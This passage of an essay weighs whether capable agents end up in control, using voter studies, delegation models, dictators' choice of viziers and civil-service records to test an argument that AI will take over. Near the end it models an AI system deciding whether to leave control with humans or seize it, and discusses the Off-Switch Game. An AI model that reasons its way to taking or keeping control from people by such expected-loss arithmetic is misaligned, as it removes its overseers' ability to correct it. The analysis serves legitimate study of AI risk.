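One can object that the leader's job is different from the expert's, as with the patient and the surgeon. An epidemiologist can estimate how many deaths closing the schools would prevent, but has no special training in deciding how much lost schooling those lives are worth. But leaders also overrule experts on questions of fact, and the experts often comply then too.

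### What voters go by

The best-known evidence that voters choose superficially comes from a study of candidates' photographs. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people pictures of the winner and the runner-up in US congressional elections and asked which looked more competent. They discarded the answers of people who recognised either face. The candidate whom most participants picked had won about 72% of the Senate races and 67% of the House races. Participants did nearly as well when they saw the faces for only one second.

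John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas then tried this with children in *Predicting Elections: Child's Play!* (2009). Swiss children aged 5 to 13 played a computer game about the voyage of Odysseus, then chose a captain for their boat from pairs of photographs of rival candidates in a French parliamentary election. The children picked the winner about 71% of the time, almost exactly as often as adults did when choosing the more competent-looking face.

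The correlation between candidates' faces and election results comes partly from where parties run their most presentable candidates. In *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes* (2009), Matthew Atkinson, Ryan Enos and Seth Hill collected ratings of 972 congressional candidates' faces and found that when an incumbent looked beatable, the opposing party tended to run a challenger with a better face. After allowing for this, they estimated that a good face gained a Senate challenger about 4 percentage points among independent voters and 1 to 3 points among party supporters. The challenger's face would not have changed the winner in any of the 99 Senate races they studied.

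In *Looking the Part* (2011), Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson combined surveys of American voters with ratings of the candidates' looks. They found that appearance mattered mostly to people who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. It had much less influence on well-informed voters and on people who rarely saw the candidates.

These results do not quite support the charge that voters ignore competence. In the study by Todorov's group, looking competent predicted the result, while looking likeable or trustworthy did not. People who are swayed by such a face seem to want a competent leader and to be using a bad indicator of competence. (Looks can matter in other ways as well. In Finland, Niclas Berggren, Henrik Jordahl and Panu Poutvaara found that beauty was a better predictor of votes than looking competent.)

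Voters use other shortcuts too. According to research that Jokela and colleagues review, people who face a long list of candidates may vote for a local celebrity or favour names at a particular place in the alphabet. More sensibly, they may also consider a candidate's occupation or education. Danish voters, for example, regard candidates with a university degree as more competent than those without one. If Carnes and Lupu are right about degrees, this shortcut is presumably better than going by the alphabet, but still not very good.

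Party influences voters much more than any of these. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, in *Democracy in America?* (2020), asked Americans to choose between invented candidates whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. Some of the candidates had also taken an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. These candidates lost about 12% of their votes as a result. But Graham and Svolik estimated that in realistic contests only about 3.5% of voters would cross party lines to punish such a position.

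The experiment was about respect for democracy, so it doesn't measure how voters respond to incompetence. But if so few people will abandon their party over an attack on elections or courts, it seems unlikely that many would leave it because the other party's candidate manages budgets better.

There is also evidence that voters care about competence. Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes have for decades ranked politicians' competence among their top three reasons for choosing a party, alongside ideology and particular issues. People may give pollsters the reasons they would like to have, so how they vote is more convincing evidence. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazil's random audits of municipal spending. When auditors published evidence of corruption before an election, the mayor was less likely to be re-elected, especially in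 places with a local radio station.

If voters choose weak leaders mainly out of ignorance, then telling them the facts should change their votes. Thad Dunning and colleagues tested this in seven coordinated randomised trials across six countries, reported in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019). Voters received information about how their politicians had performed, but overall it had no detectable effect on how they voted. Perhaps the campaigns were too small or too late, and the Brazilian audits show that news of wrongdoing can affect votes. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute most choices of weak leaders to ignorance.

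### When such a choice is a mistake

Suppose a voter cares most about keeping the small hospital in her town open. One candidate for the regional council is a gifted administrator who wants to close it. The other is a poor administrator whose party has always defended it. She knows this and votes for the poor administrator. She chose well by her own aims, because a vote for the gifted one would have helped to close the hospital more efficiently.

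Her choice may still be bad for the region, but that wouldn't show that she reasoned badly about her own aims. If one large hospital would save more lives than several small ones, the region would have been better off with the administrator. An economist might also object that she should care about growth instead of hospitals, but that would be a criticism of her aims rather than her reasoning.

Only her own aims matter for the rational-agent claim. She reasoned well by those aims and knowingly helped the less capable candidate into office, so her vote counts against that claim. A voter who wants a competent leader but picks the less capable candidate because his face looks competent has made a mistake, and that vote counts only against the strict claim.

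To vote as she did, the first voter has to know what the candidates will try to do in office. A party label is a cheap way to find out. Reading up on 76 candidates would take her days, whereas the label is on the poster. It is informative because parties can turn away people whose views don't fit. Competence is harder to observe from outside, and it is only good news if the politician's aims are acceptable, since an able opponent will do more of what she dreads. (Economists have formal models of why a principal might prefer a loyal delegate to an abler one.)

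This defence of party voting holds only to the extent that voters have aims of their own that the party label helps them pursue. *Party over Policy* (2003), an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, casts some doubt on whether they do. Cohen described a welfare policy to American students and told them which party supported it. The students tended to favour whatever their own party was said to support, whether the policy was generous or harsh, and did not think that the party had influenced them. People like this take their aims from the label, so it can't guide them to a candidate who shares aims of their own. They might value their party's victory for its own sake, in which case voting for its weak candidate serves their aim. Or they might believe that they are voting for good welfare policy, and be mistaken.

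One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends ten minutes on the choice and the rest of the evening with her children may be using her time well. Millions of people can each reason this way and together elect someone most of them would have rejected after a month's study. The rational-agent claim is hard to apply here because the electorate as a whole gives the control, but it doesn't reason about its aims as a person does. The clearest political counterexamples to the claim are voters like the one with the hospital, who know that their candidate is weaker and have a reason to prefer him anyway.

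### Intelligence and power

So far, capability has meant things like reasoning, leadership and running a town's finances. Politicians also have to win power, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) shows in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* why it matters whether skill at that counts as capability too.

Patel once defined intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that the definition would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel considers these men competent and clever, but nobody who imagines a superintelligence pictures a stronger version of Trump.

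If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then, as Patel points out, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and "the physicists are not running the world". Patel suspects that extreme power may have even less to do with this kind of intelligence than with height. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority.

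The step from the first definition to Stalin is too quick. People keep their abilities when they change places. If Stalin had swapped jobs with a postal clerk in Lisbon in 1940, he would have had the same abilities but almost none of the power. Comparing their abilities means asking how much each could achieve from the same starting position. A ruler who inherited a throne might do very badly in such a comparison, but Stalin, who rose from cobbler's son to dictator, would presumably do well.

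If skill at winning power counts as capability, then a charming candidate who wins despite knowing little about government was the more capable one at what decided the election, and the result is not a counterexample. But the claim that more capable agents end up in control then means little more than that those who are best at getting control tend to get it. It isn't completely empty, since luck and inheritance also put people in power. Still, anyone who uses it to predict what AI systems will do must first show that those systems will be good at getting power, and skill at physics or programming would not establish that.

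If skill at winning power instead doesn't count as capability, the counterexample stands, because people who are worse at understanding the world regularly govern people who are better at it. But capability in this sense is a poor guide to who rules. Sweden's mayors, for example, have lower scores than its doctors. There is therefore no strong general pattern among humans to support the argument that machines will rule us because they will understand the world better than we do.

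Patel applies this to AI. Companies make their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel argues that success at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power. The effects of intelligence are clearer for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

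Some readers replied that Patel had shown much less than it seemed. They argued that power may depend on several traits, including intelligence, and that it is hard to imagine someone with an IQ of 70 becoming president. Suppose that gaining power depends equally on five unrelated traits: intelligence, charm, ambition, stamina and tolerance for risk. A person who is one in a million on the five combined will on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on each. That person would be more intelligent than about 98% of people, but roughly 17,000 in every million would be more intelligent still. Intelligence could therefore matter as much as each of the other traits without physicists holding power. The Swedish scores fit this picture fairly well, since MPs score clearly above average and clearly below doctors.

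A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, addresses the point about groups. Its author argues that people need one another to carry out complicated plans, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct others, and human psychology and history determine who that is. In the author's view, an AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that share a goal, so it would not need a leader like Trump to hold them together. The author also thinks a system trained on the right data could understand abstract ideas as well as a great physicist and people as well as a politician.

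Patel's own scenario is not very reassuring, because being outcompeted by automated firms may not differ much from being outthought by them. A company usually outcompetes its rivals by making better decisions about what to stock, where to build and whom to hire. Whether thousands of copies would cooperate is a separate question, since each would be working on a different task with different information.

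The argument about AI avoids the dilemma because the superintelligence in its first premise is also better than humans at persuasion. Such a system would be more capable than any politician, whether or not skill at winning power counts as part of capability. But including persuasion makes the premise harder to satisfy. A system that proves theorems and writes software better than any human, but is no better than a middling candidate at winning people's trust, would not be a superintelligence in the sense the argument needs. The human record also gives little reason to expect such a system to end up in charge.

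## Why it can be rational to choose the less competent delegate

The voter who backed a poor administrator to keep her hospital open accepted a less competent leader to get one who shared her aim. Economists have a simple model for working out how much competence is worth giving up in such an exchange.

### Error and bias

Suppose a town council must choose someone to decide how many beds the local hospital staffs each week. The right number, by the council's own standards, changes with the flu and the weather, and the council can't predict it. One candidate is a retired shopkeeper who wants exactly what the council wants but often misjudges the week ahead. The other is a former ward manager who always knows how many beds the council would choose if it had her knowledge, but she would staff more than that because she thinks the council is stingy.

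A delegate's *bias* is the distance between the decision they aim for and the one the principal would want. Their *error* is how far they land from what they aimed for. With a bias of b and an error of e in a particular week, the delegate misses the council's ideal by b + e. The usual assumption is that the cost of a miss is its square, so ten beds out is four times as bad as five. The cost for the week is then (b + e)², or b² + 2be + e². If errors average out to zero over many weeks, so does the middle term, and the average of e² is the variance of the errors. This gives

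expected cost = variance + bias².

The shopkeeper's errors have a standard deviation of five beds, so their variance is 25. The ward manager makes no errors, so the council's loss from choosing her is only the square of her bias.

| Delegate | Variance | Bias | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Ward manager who wants 4 extra beds | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Ward manager who wants 6 extra beds | 0 | 6 | 36 |

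The council should choose the manager if her bias is below 5 and the shopkeeper if it is above 5.

When the council rightly picks the shopkeeper, its choice is a counterexample to both the strict claim and the rational-agent claim. The council knows he is worse at judging how many beds it needs, but giving him the final say is still the right choice given its aims.

The manager could hit the council's number every week if she chose to, so she is no less able than the shopkeeper to staff the hospital as the council would like. A defender could still call the shopkeeper more capable by counting willingness to do what the council wants as part of capability. But then the claim becomes that people who reason well choose whoever will serve them best, which is probably true but has no bearing on whether intelligence leads to control.

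### Caps, advice and vetoes

So far the delegate could choose any number. The economist Bengt Holmström, who introduced the formal problem in the 1970s, asked which choices a principal should allow. In his best-known case, set out in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011), the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, and the expert always wants a fixed amount more than the right decision. Holmström's solution is to set a cap and let the expert choose freely below it. Discretion lets delegates use what they know, but it also lets them follow their bias, as *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains. The more biased the expert, the lower the cap should be.

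Capping the number of beds the ward manager can staff can make her a better choice than the shopkeeper. Suppose the right number is equally likely to be anything from 50 to just over 67. The shopkeeper can't predict it at all and always staffs the number in the middle, so his average squared error is 25, as before. The manager wants six extra beds, so without a cap her average squared error is 36. The best cap is six below the top of the range, or about 61. When the right number is below about 55, she still staffs six too many. Above that, she staffs to the cap and misses by anything from six too many to six too few. Her average squared error falls to about 19, so the council should hire her.

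The case for the loyal layperson is therefore strongest when the principal can't limit what the expert does. Voters choosing a head of government often can't, because nobody can specify before an election which response to an unforeseen war would be excessive. They can still set some limits in a constitution. The economists Laussel and Long model voters who write a constitution without knowing what future politicians will want, and find that it should set both a minimum and a maximum for policy.

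The council could also keep the decision and ask the manager for advice, but she has a reason to exaggerate. If she says 70 whenever she thinks 64, the council will learn to discount her figures and will miss some of what she knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better to give control to the better-informed party than to ask for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. This is much like comparing the manager's bias with 5. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because the expert then proposes whatever the principal won't veto.

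There are sound reasons to give the final say over a matter to either an expert or a layperson. The better choice depends on weighing what the expert knows against what the expert wants.

### The ally principle and its exceptions

In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) define political scientists' *ally principle* as the rule that, all else equal, principals will rationally give more authority to delegates who share their preferences. They add that the principle has failed in many historical cases.

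The ally principle applies only when all else is equal, so it is not a reason to choose an incompetent friend over a competent stranger. In the bed example, it means the council should take the less biased of two candidates with the same variance. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) reports that in the standard models, including that of Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz, the principle holds when delegates differ only in their aims. It can fail when they also differ in capacity or don't know all the facts. The ward manager with a bias of 4 is an exception of this kind, because she is the better choice even though she disagrees with the council more than the shopkeeper does.

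*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) found that surprisingly many of the usual results about delegation depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy one chooses, and that surprisingly few depend on the principal's dislike of risk.

In some odder exceptions, the principal prefers a delegate who disagrees with it even though a like-minded one is just as able. In Jo's own model, a subordinate in an agency drafts a policy, and the boss can change it only by spending time and effort. Suppose the council wants 60 beds, the hospital's staff want 70, and any director will leave the staff's plan alone if it is within four beds of what the director wants. Under a director who wants 60, the staff will submit a plan for 64, and the director will accept it. Under one who wants 56, they will submit 60, so the council should appoint a director who wants fewer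 beds than it does.

Ball and Gao find another exception when delegates have to work to become informed. A principal can encourage that work by ruling out the safe, middling decision a delegate would make if they learned nothing. If the delegate fully agrees with the principal, the principal would also want that decision from an uninformed delegate, so ruling it out harms the principal. A slightly biased delegate would make a different decision if uninformed, and forbidding that one does less harm. For some levels of effort needed to gather information, the principal is therefore better off with slight disagreement than with none.

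A result of Anesi and Seidmann's bears more directly on the rational-agent claim. In it, the principal prefers the less expert of two equally biased delegates. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right number of beds is equally likely to be 40, 60, 80 or 100, and both candidates want 20 more than the council does. The council publishes a list of permitted numbers, and a candidate who is indifferent between two of them takes the lower.

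If the expert can always tell which week it is, the best list is 50, 70, 90 and 110. When the right number is 40, she wants 60; 50 and 70 are equally close to that, and she takes 50. She chooses ten beds too many in every kind of week, for an average loss of 100. The council can't simply list the four right numbers, because she would then choose 60 in a week that needed 40.

Suppose instead that the delegate is an amateur who can't tell a 60-bed week from an 80-bed week. The council can offer him 45, 75 and 105. He takes 45 when the right number is 40, 75 when it is 60 or 80, and 105 when it is 100. He misses by 5, 15, 5 and 5 beds, an average squared error of 75. The council does better with the amateur because his list needs fewer numbers, so the gaps between them can be wider, which makes the next number up less tempting.

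Anesi and Seidmann prove that if there are at least four possible situations, then at every intermediate level of bias some amateur is a better delegate than the expert. If the bias is very small, the expert is at least as good, and if it is very large, there's no point in delegating. They conclude that even if political appointees are less expert than other officials, it doesn't follow that anyone sacrificed competence for loyalty. This result is a bigger problem for the rational-agent claim than the shopkeeper case, because the council has good reason to prefer the amateur even though he is no more loyal than the expert.

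It is harder to say how often real principals follow the ally principle, because researchers have no good direct measure of a government agency's preferences. According to Jo's review, most researchers instead compare periods when one party controls both the legislature and the executive with periods of divided control. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that after the Second World War, the US Congress delegated less under divided government. Craig Volden found no such link in American states' running of a welfare programme from 1935 to 1996. These tests are indirect and their results conflict, so they give only weak support to the idea that legislators follow the principle.

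### Subordinates who might take over

The shopkeeper's lack of skill was a drawback that the council put up with. For some principals, a subordinate's skill is itself the danger.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits "Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier, or chief minister, can be tempted to join a plot against the ruler. A clever vizier is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots will succeed. Vulnerable rulers therefore have reason to hire mediocre ministers.

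Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an able general makes no mistakes but has a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler, while a mediocre general has only a 1% chance but makes mistakes that do the ruler 25 units of harm. If the ruler rates being overthrown as 400 units of harm, the expected harm is 40 from the able general and 25 + 4 = 29 from the mediocre one, so he should appoint the mediocre one. A ruler who could expect a comfortable exile might rate losing power at only 200. The expected harm would then be 20 from the able general and 27 from the mediocre one, so he should appoint the able one.

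Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, argue that rulers can push themselves towards the first case. Repression makes an overthrow less likely, but a ruler who has jailed or killed opponents can expect worse treatment from whoever replaces him, so he puts more weight on loyalty. They use this to help explain disastrous decisions by dictators, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union.

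A capable subordinate can endanger a ruler just by failing to defend him. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), the subordinate decides how loyal to be, and this affects whether the ruler survives. An able official can expect a job under the next ruler too, so he has less reason to take risks for the present one. Jack Paine applies similar reasoning to armies in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may stand aside during an uprising. Paine thinks dictators fear this more than a coup. A competent army will defend the ruler reliably only if the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including the army's officers.

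Some evidence suggests that rulers do weigh these dangers. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, collected data on over 10,000 appointments to the Chinese army. Officers with factional ties to the leader generally did better. Leaders put more weight on such ties when domestic threats were high, and favoured experienced officers when the threats were foreign. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced all the main results from the same data, including that combat experience helped officers only in periods of foreign threat. This fits the arithmetic above, since a mediocre general's mistakes do much more harm when another country might invade. But personal ties are an imperfect measure of loyalty, and leaders may also promote people they know because they can better judge those people's ability.

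Alexander Wagner's *Loyalty and Competence*, a study of public agencies, only partly supports this explanation. Governments had highly competent officials where there were few opportunities for bribes and where careers were long, as one would expect if competent officials are safe to appoint only when they have little reason to be disloyal. But officials were also highly competent in the most powerful agencies, where disloyalty would do the most damage, so governments don't simply fill their most important offices with loyal but mediocre people.

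A voter and a dictator can both choose a loyal candidate over an able one, but their reasons differ. Suppose a minister agrees with the principal about every policy, and imagine making that minister more and more able. The voter keeps gaining, because her policies are carried out better and the minister can't take her place. The dictator gains at first but may come to regret it, because the minister could run the same policies without him. (Voters share the dictator's worry to some extent if they think a leader might abolish elections.)

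A dictator who reasons well and appoints a mediocre general is a counterexample to the rational-agent claim in the argument about AI. But he chooses this general because he thinks an abler one would be harder to keep under control. His choice is therefore some evidence for the lasting-control claim, or at least evidence that people with a great deal at stake believe something like it.

### What the model leaves out

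The example so far assumed that the council knows the ward manager's bias. Usually a principal has to guess, and that uncertainty itself lowers the expected value of delegating. Suppose ward managers have no bias on average, but their individual biases have a standard deviation of six beds. The expected value of b² for a manager chosen at random is then 36, the same as for one known to want six extra beds. The council should therefore prefer the shopkeeper, even though it has no reason to think that managers want more beds than it does. Uncertainty about bias may explain some of the distrust of experts that looks like prejudice. It is also why a party label is useful to voters who know little else about a candidate.

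The problem may be worse when the delegate is an AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the standard remedies for disloyal delegates, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on systems that act at superhuman speed and make decisions people can't interpret. Any estimate of such a system's bias would then be very uncertain, and a principal should add that uncertainty to the expected loss from delegating to it.

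Measuring harm by squared error also assumes that good weeks can make up for a bad one. Suppose the shopkeeper's errors follow a bell curve, and a shortage of more than 15 beds would lead to deaths. The chance of such a shortage is only about 0.14% in any one week, but about 29% over 250 weeks, a little under five years. The manager who always staffs six too many will never cause one. If some errors are irreversible, the manager's predictable bias can be better than the shopkeeper's honest mistakes, even when the formula favours the shopkeeper.

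Delegation can also be hard to reverse. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that as governments replace staff with AI systems, they lose the expertise they would need to take the work back. A council that might never be able to dismiss the ward manager should accept less bias in the manager than one that can reconsider every year.

Delegates may also change once in office. The shopkeeper might come to like being thanked by nurses and start adding beds. He remains a better choice than a manager with a bias of 6 only while his own bias stays below about 3.3, since 25 + 3.3² is roughly 6². People who choose a delegate for loyalty rely on it lasting, but holding power gives the delegate new interests. In a model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the delegate can even try to become the principal.

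Finally, competence in the model means only knowing what to do, whereas the voter with the small hospital was worried about an opponent who is good at getting things done. If an administrator wants to cut 20 beds and succeeds, the council's loss is 400. If the administrator wants the same cut but is so disorganised that only five beds are cut, the loss is 25.

### An AI system as the principal

In all these cases the principal chose between two delegates and rejected the more capable one. In the argument about AI, the principal may be more capable than the delegate. Suppose a highly capable AI system controls the hospital's beds and is deciding whether to give that control to a human.

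Bias is the distance from what the principal wants, so the system has no bias when judged by its own aims. Suppose its errors have a variance of 1 and the human's have a variance of 25. If the system keeps control, its expected loss is 1. If it hands control to a human with exactly the same aims, its expected loss is 25, and the loss is greater if their aims differ. Handing over control therefore increases the expected loss by at least 24.

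The human might know something that the system doesn't. For instance, the system's variance might be 36 and the human's 25 on the question of what patients would rather put up with. The human is then more capable at this task, so handing over the decision is not a counterexample to the claim that less capable agents are never given control. The system could also ask the human and keep the decision for itself. It would gain by giving up control only if the human could not, or would not, share that knowledge.

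*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a well-known formal case of this kind. It describes a robot that tries to do what its human wants but isn't sure what that is. If the human chooses well, the robot has a reason to let itself be switched off, because the human's decision is evidence of what the human wants. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the human makes enough mistakes. A system that got better at predicting what people want would have less need to defer to them on these grounds.

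The system may instead value human control for its own sake. Parents sometimes let a seventeen-year-old choose a university course even though they believe they would choose better themselves, because they think it should be the child's decision. If the system places a value V on human control, it should hand over control when V exceeds 24. If the human also wants three more beds than the system thinks best, V has to exceed 33.

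A system that met this condition would be a counterexample to the rational-agent claim, because it would know that the human was less capable and still have good reason, by its own aims, to give the human control. The claim covers every agent that reasons well, whatever its aims, so the example matters even if no such system exists. Someone defending the claim would have to show that valuing human control is a failure of reasoning, and the argument about AI gives no reason to think it is.

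But the arithmetic doesn't make a high V likely. Humans often prefer to keep control. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014) that people in experiments would give up expected earnings to make a decision themselves. A system that valued its own control in this way would have a negative V.

Principals also have reasons to hand over control that are not in the model. A busy minister leaves decisions to less able deputies because she has no time to make them all herself, although an AI system that can run many copies of itself would presumably have less need to. Principals also give up control to make their promises believable. Ball and Gao cite Kenneth Rogoff's argument that a government can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, because the government would be tempted to break its own promises.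 An AI system might have a similar reason to put a decision out of its own control if people would not otherwise cooperate with it.

The same calculation applies to whether a system would want to take control that humans already hold, the third premise of the argument about AI. Leaving aside the harm and risk of a struggle, a system would prefer to leave humans in charge if V is above 24 and to take over if it is below. Once a system is much better than humans, further improvement hardly changes this threshold, which rises only to 25 for a perfect system with a variance of 0. Raising V from 20 to 30, by contrast, reverses the system's preference. Higher stakes would also raise the threshold. If the system could run every hospital in the country, human errors would do far more harm by its standards, and it would have to value human control correspondingly more to leave the decisions to us.

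## How non-experts keep control over experts

Even well-chosen leaders give orders to people who know more than they do, so this half of the political counterargument doesn't depend on voters making mistakes. Countries deliberately give non-experts authority over experts. People with no medical training run health ministries, civilians command armies, and twelve jurors who have never studied law can acquit a defendant whom the judge would have convicted.

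We can tell whether a minister or her officials are in control by finding cases where they disagreed and seeing whose decision stood. An organisation chart doesn't show this, and if they always agree, we can't tell whose decision would prevail.

### Ministers and civil servants

One reason not to insist that the health minister be a doctor is that doctors are only one of the groups involved in healthcare, as Walsh (2025) points out in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*. A minister also has to think about nurses, patients, the budget and the law.

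Britain keeps a public record of some disagreements between ministers and officials. The most senior official in each department answers to Parliament for its spending. This official must object to a minister's plan if they think it is improper, unworkable, poor value or beyond the department's powers. If the minister insists, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The government has normally published these orders since 2011, and its collection, *Ministerial Directions*, runs to 2026.

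In 2020, for example, ministers wanted to join a bid for OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. According to Prospect's *No minister*, the department's top official warned that the government could lose its entire investment. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, ordered the department to go ahead, and it did. Another minister wanted to give Royal Mail staff more shares in the company. Civil Service World's *Sajid Javid overrules Martin Donnelly on Royal Mail shares* quotes a letter in which his official called the plan poor value but promised to carry out a written instruction "without delay".

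Ministers pass the test in these cases, but the record leaves out many disagreements. The Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, reports that ministers who receive such warnings normally choose another option, so officials often get their way before there is anything to publish. Some of these ministers have presumably learned something, while others may just want to avoid a public row. The record also misses cases in which officials kept quiet, which they may do because asking for a direction can damage their careers. Prospect mentions a £10 billion computer system for the health service that went ahead without a direction, although civil servants had clear concerns.

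Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, thought that officials had the advantage over their political masters. In an essay on bureaucracy reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he wrote that the political master always faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an expert, whether the master is a king, a parliament, an elected president or the people voting in a referendum. Officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret, and they resist when a parliament tries to investigate for itself. Weber gives the example of Frederick the Great, the absolute ruler of eighteenth-century Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

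Frederick the Great had more legal power than any modern minister and still failed to control his officials. Weber thought absolute monarchs were in some ways the weakest masters of all, because they heard only what their officials told them, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism.

But Weber argued that being indispensable does not by itself give officials power. Slave economies could not do without slaves, he pointed out, yet the slaves had no power. He described the individual official as a small cog that can neither start the machine nor stop it. An invading army only has to replace the people at the top, and the rest of the administration will work for it. When Otto von Bismarck resigned after decades in power, he was surprised to see his ministers carry on as if nothing much had happened. In Weber's account, officials can frustrate an order they dislike,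 but they generally don't choose who gives the orders.

It is hard to measure how much officials steer decisions today, because officials won't readily admit to it and politicians don't want to look dependent. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, avoided this problem with experiments on politicians and officials in five political systems. To find out whether officials would use information to influence policy, they gave one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a statement admitting that they would. Each official reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell which individuals had agreed with the extra one. If the averages were, say, 2.0 and 2.6, then about 60% of the second group must have agreed with it.

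The politicians chose what to read from an online board of information sources, so the researchers could see how much the politicians relied on their officials. The study found that officials were generally willing to influence decisions through how they presented information, that politicians relied on what officials told them, and that the presentation changed which policy politicians preferred. Officials are therefore able and willing to steer politicians' decisions, but the experiments can't show how many real decisions would have gone differently without that influence.

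### Deciding and signing

A minister who signs whatever her officials put in front of her has the right to decide but may not be deciding anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*.

In their model, a principal and a subordinate can each put effort into learning about a set of possible projects. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. In the simplest version, the same project is best for both of them with probability α, and otherwise his favourite is worth nothing to her. If her favourite is worth B, she can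 expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

minus the cost of her effort.

Suppose a minister has time to understand 10% of the proposals that reach her, her officials understand 90%, and the same option is best for both sides 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, she decides 100 for herself, and in 18 of those she overrules the officials' recommendation. Of the other 900, the officials understand 810, and she signs whatever they recommend. In 162 of these she would have chosen differently if she had understood the proposal. Nobody understands the last 90, so no one acts on them.

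The minister won all 18 open disagreements, so an observer who counted only those would conclude that she was in complete control. But she also lost 162 that she never knew about. The test therefore has to include disagreements that would have arisen if the non-expert had understood the choice, and those rarely leave a record.

Still, the minister has not lost control in the way that Frederick did, when he knew exactly what he wanted and didn't get it. She signs because doing so gets her the option she would have picked in 648 of the 810 cases. She can also pull out any file, study it and overrule the officials, though she often lacks the knowledge to use that power.

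Studying more proposals takes more of the minister's time and also discourages the official. In the model, his work affects the outcome only when she doesn't decide for herself. If she studied half the proposals instead of a tenth, his expected reward for finding a good project would fall from 90% to 50% of the project's value to him, and he would put in less effort. A principal may therefore do better by leaving some proposals unstudied.

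Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when the principal is overloaded, decisions are urgent, or several superiors share oversight. Heads of government face all of these conditions, and Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive's decisions. A wide gap in expertise makes this worse. Wuttke and colleagues, writing about AI in government, cite research that found such a gap can reverse the relationship between principal and delegate, because the principal can no longer monitor or override the delegate.

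Experts have influence even without formal authority, which can be a reason to give them less authority. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models a planner who decides how much political authority each group should have. The planner gives authority only to the best informed when groups don't compete for public spending, but gives better-informed groups less authority when they do, because they already use their understanding to win a larger share. Better-informed groups still have more influence per person than everyone else. In the same model, an informed group may keep a useful analysis to itself even when sharing it would take no effort, much as Weber's officials do.

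### Soldiers and civilians

Armies are the hardest human test of whether non-experts can control experts. An official who disagrees with a minister can delay or mislead her, but soldiers can remove the government because they are better than civilians at using force.

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is the classic account of why military officers usually obey civilian leaders. Huntington recommended "objective control," in which civilians set the goals and leave officers free to run military matters, and officers stay out of politics in return. He thought that officers whom civilians treated as professionals would come to see obedience as part of their profession.

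Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats the government as a principal and the army as its delegate. According to the summary at the bookseller Powell's, Feaver argues that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. He calls misbehaviour "shirking", which covers deliberate delay, leaking to newspapers, and exaggerating the cost of a plan one dislikes.

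Suppose a general would gain 10 by following his own plan instead of the president's, and lose 60 if she dismissed him. If there is a 50% chance that she finds out and a 60% chance that she then dismisses him, his expected loss from disobeying is 18. That is more than the 10 he would gain, so he obeys. If she is so unpopular that she would dismiss him only 20% of the time if she found out, his expected loss falls to 6 and he follows his own plan.

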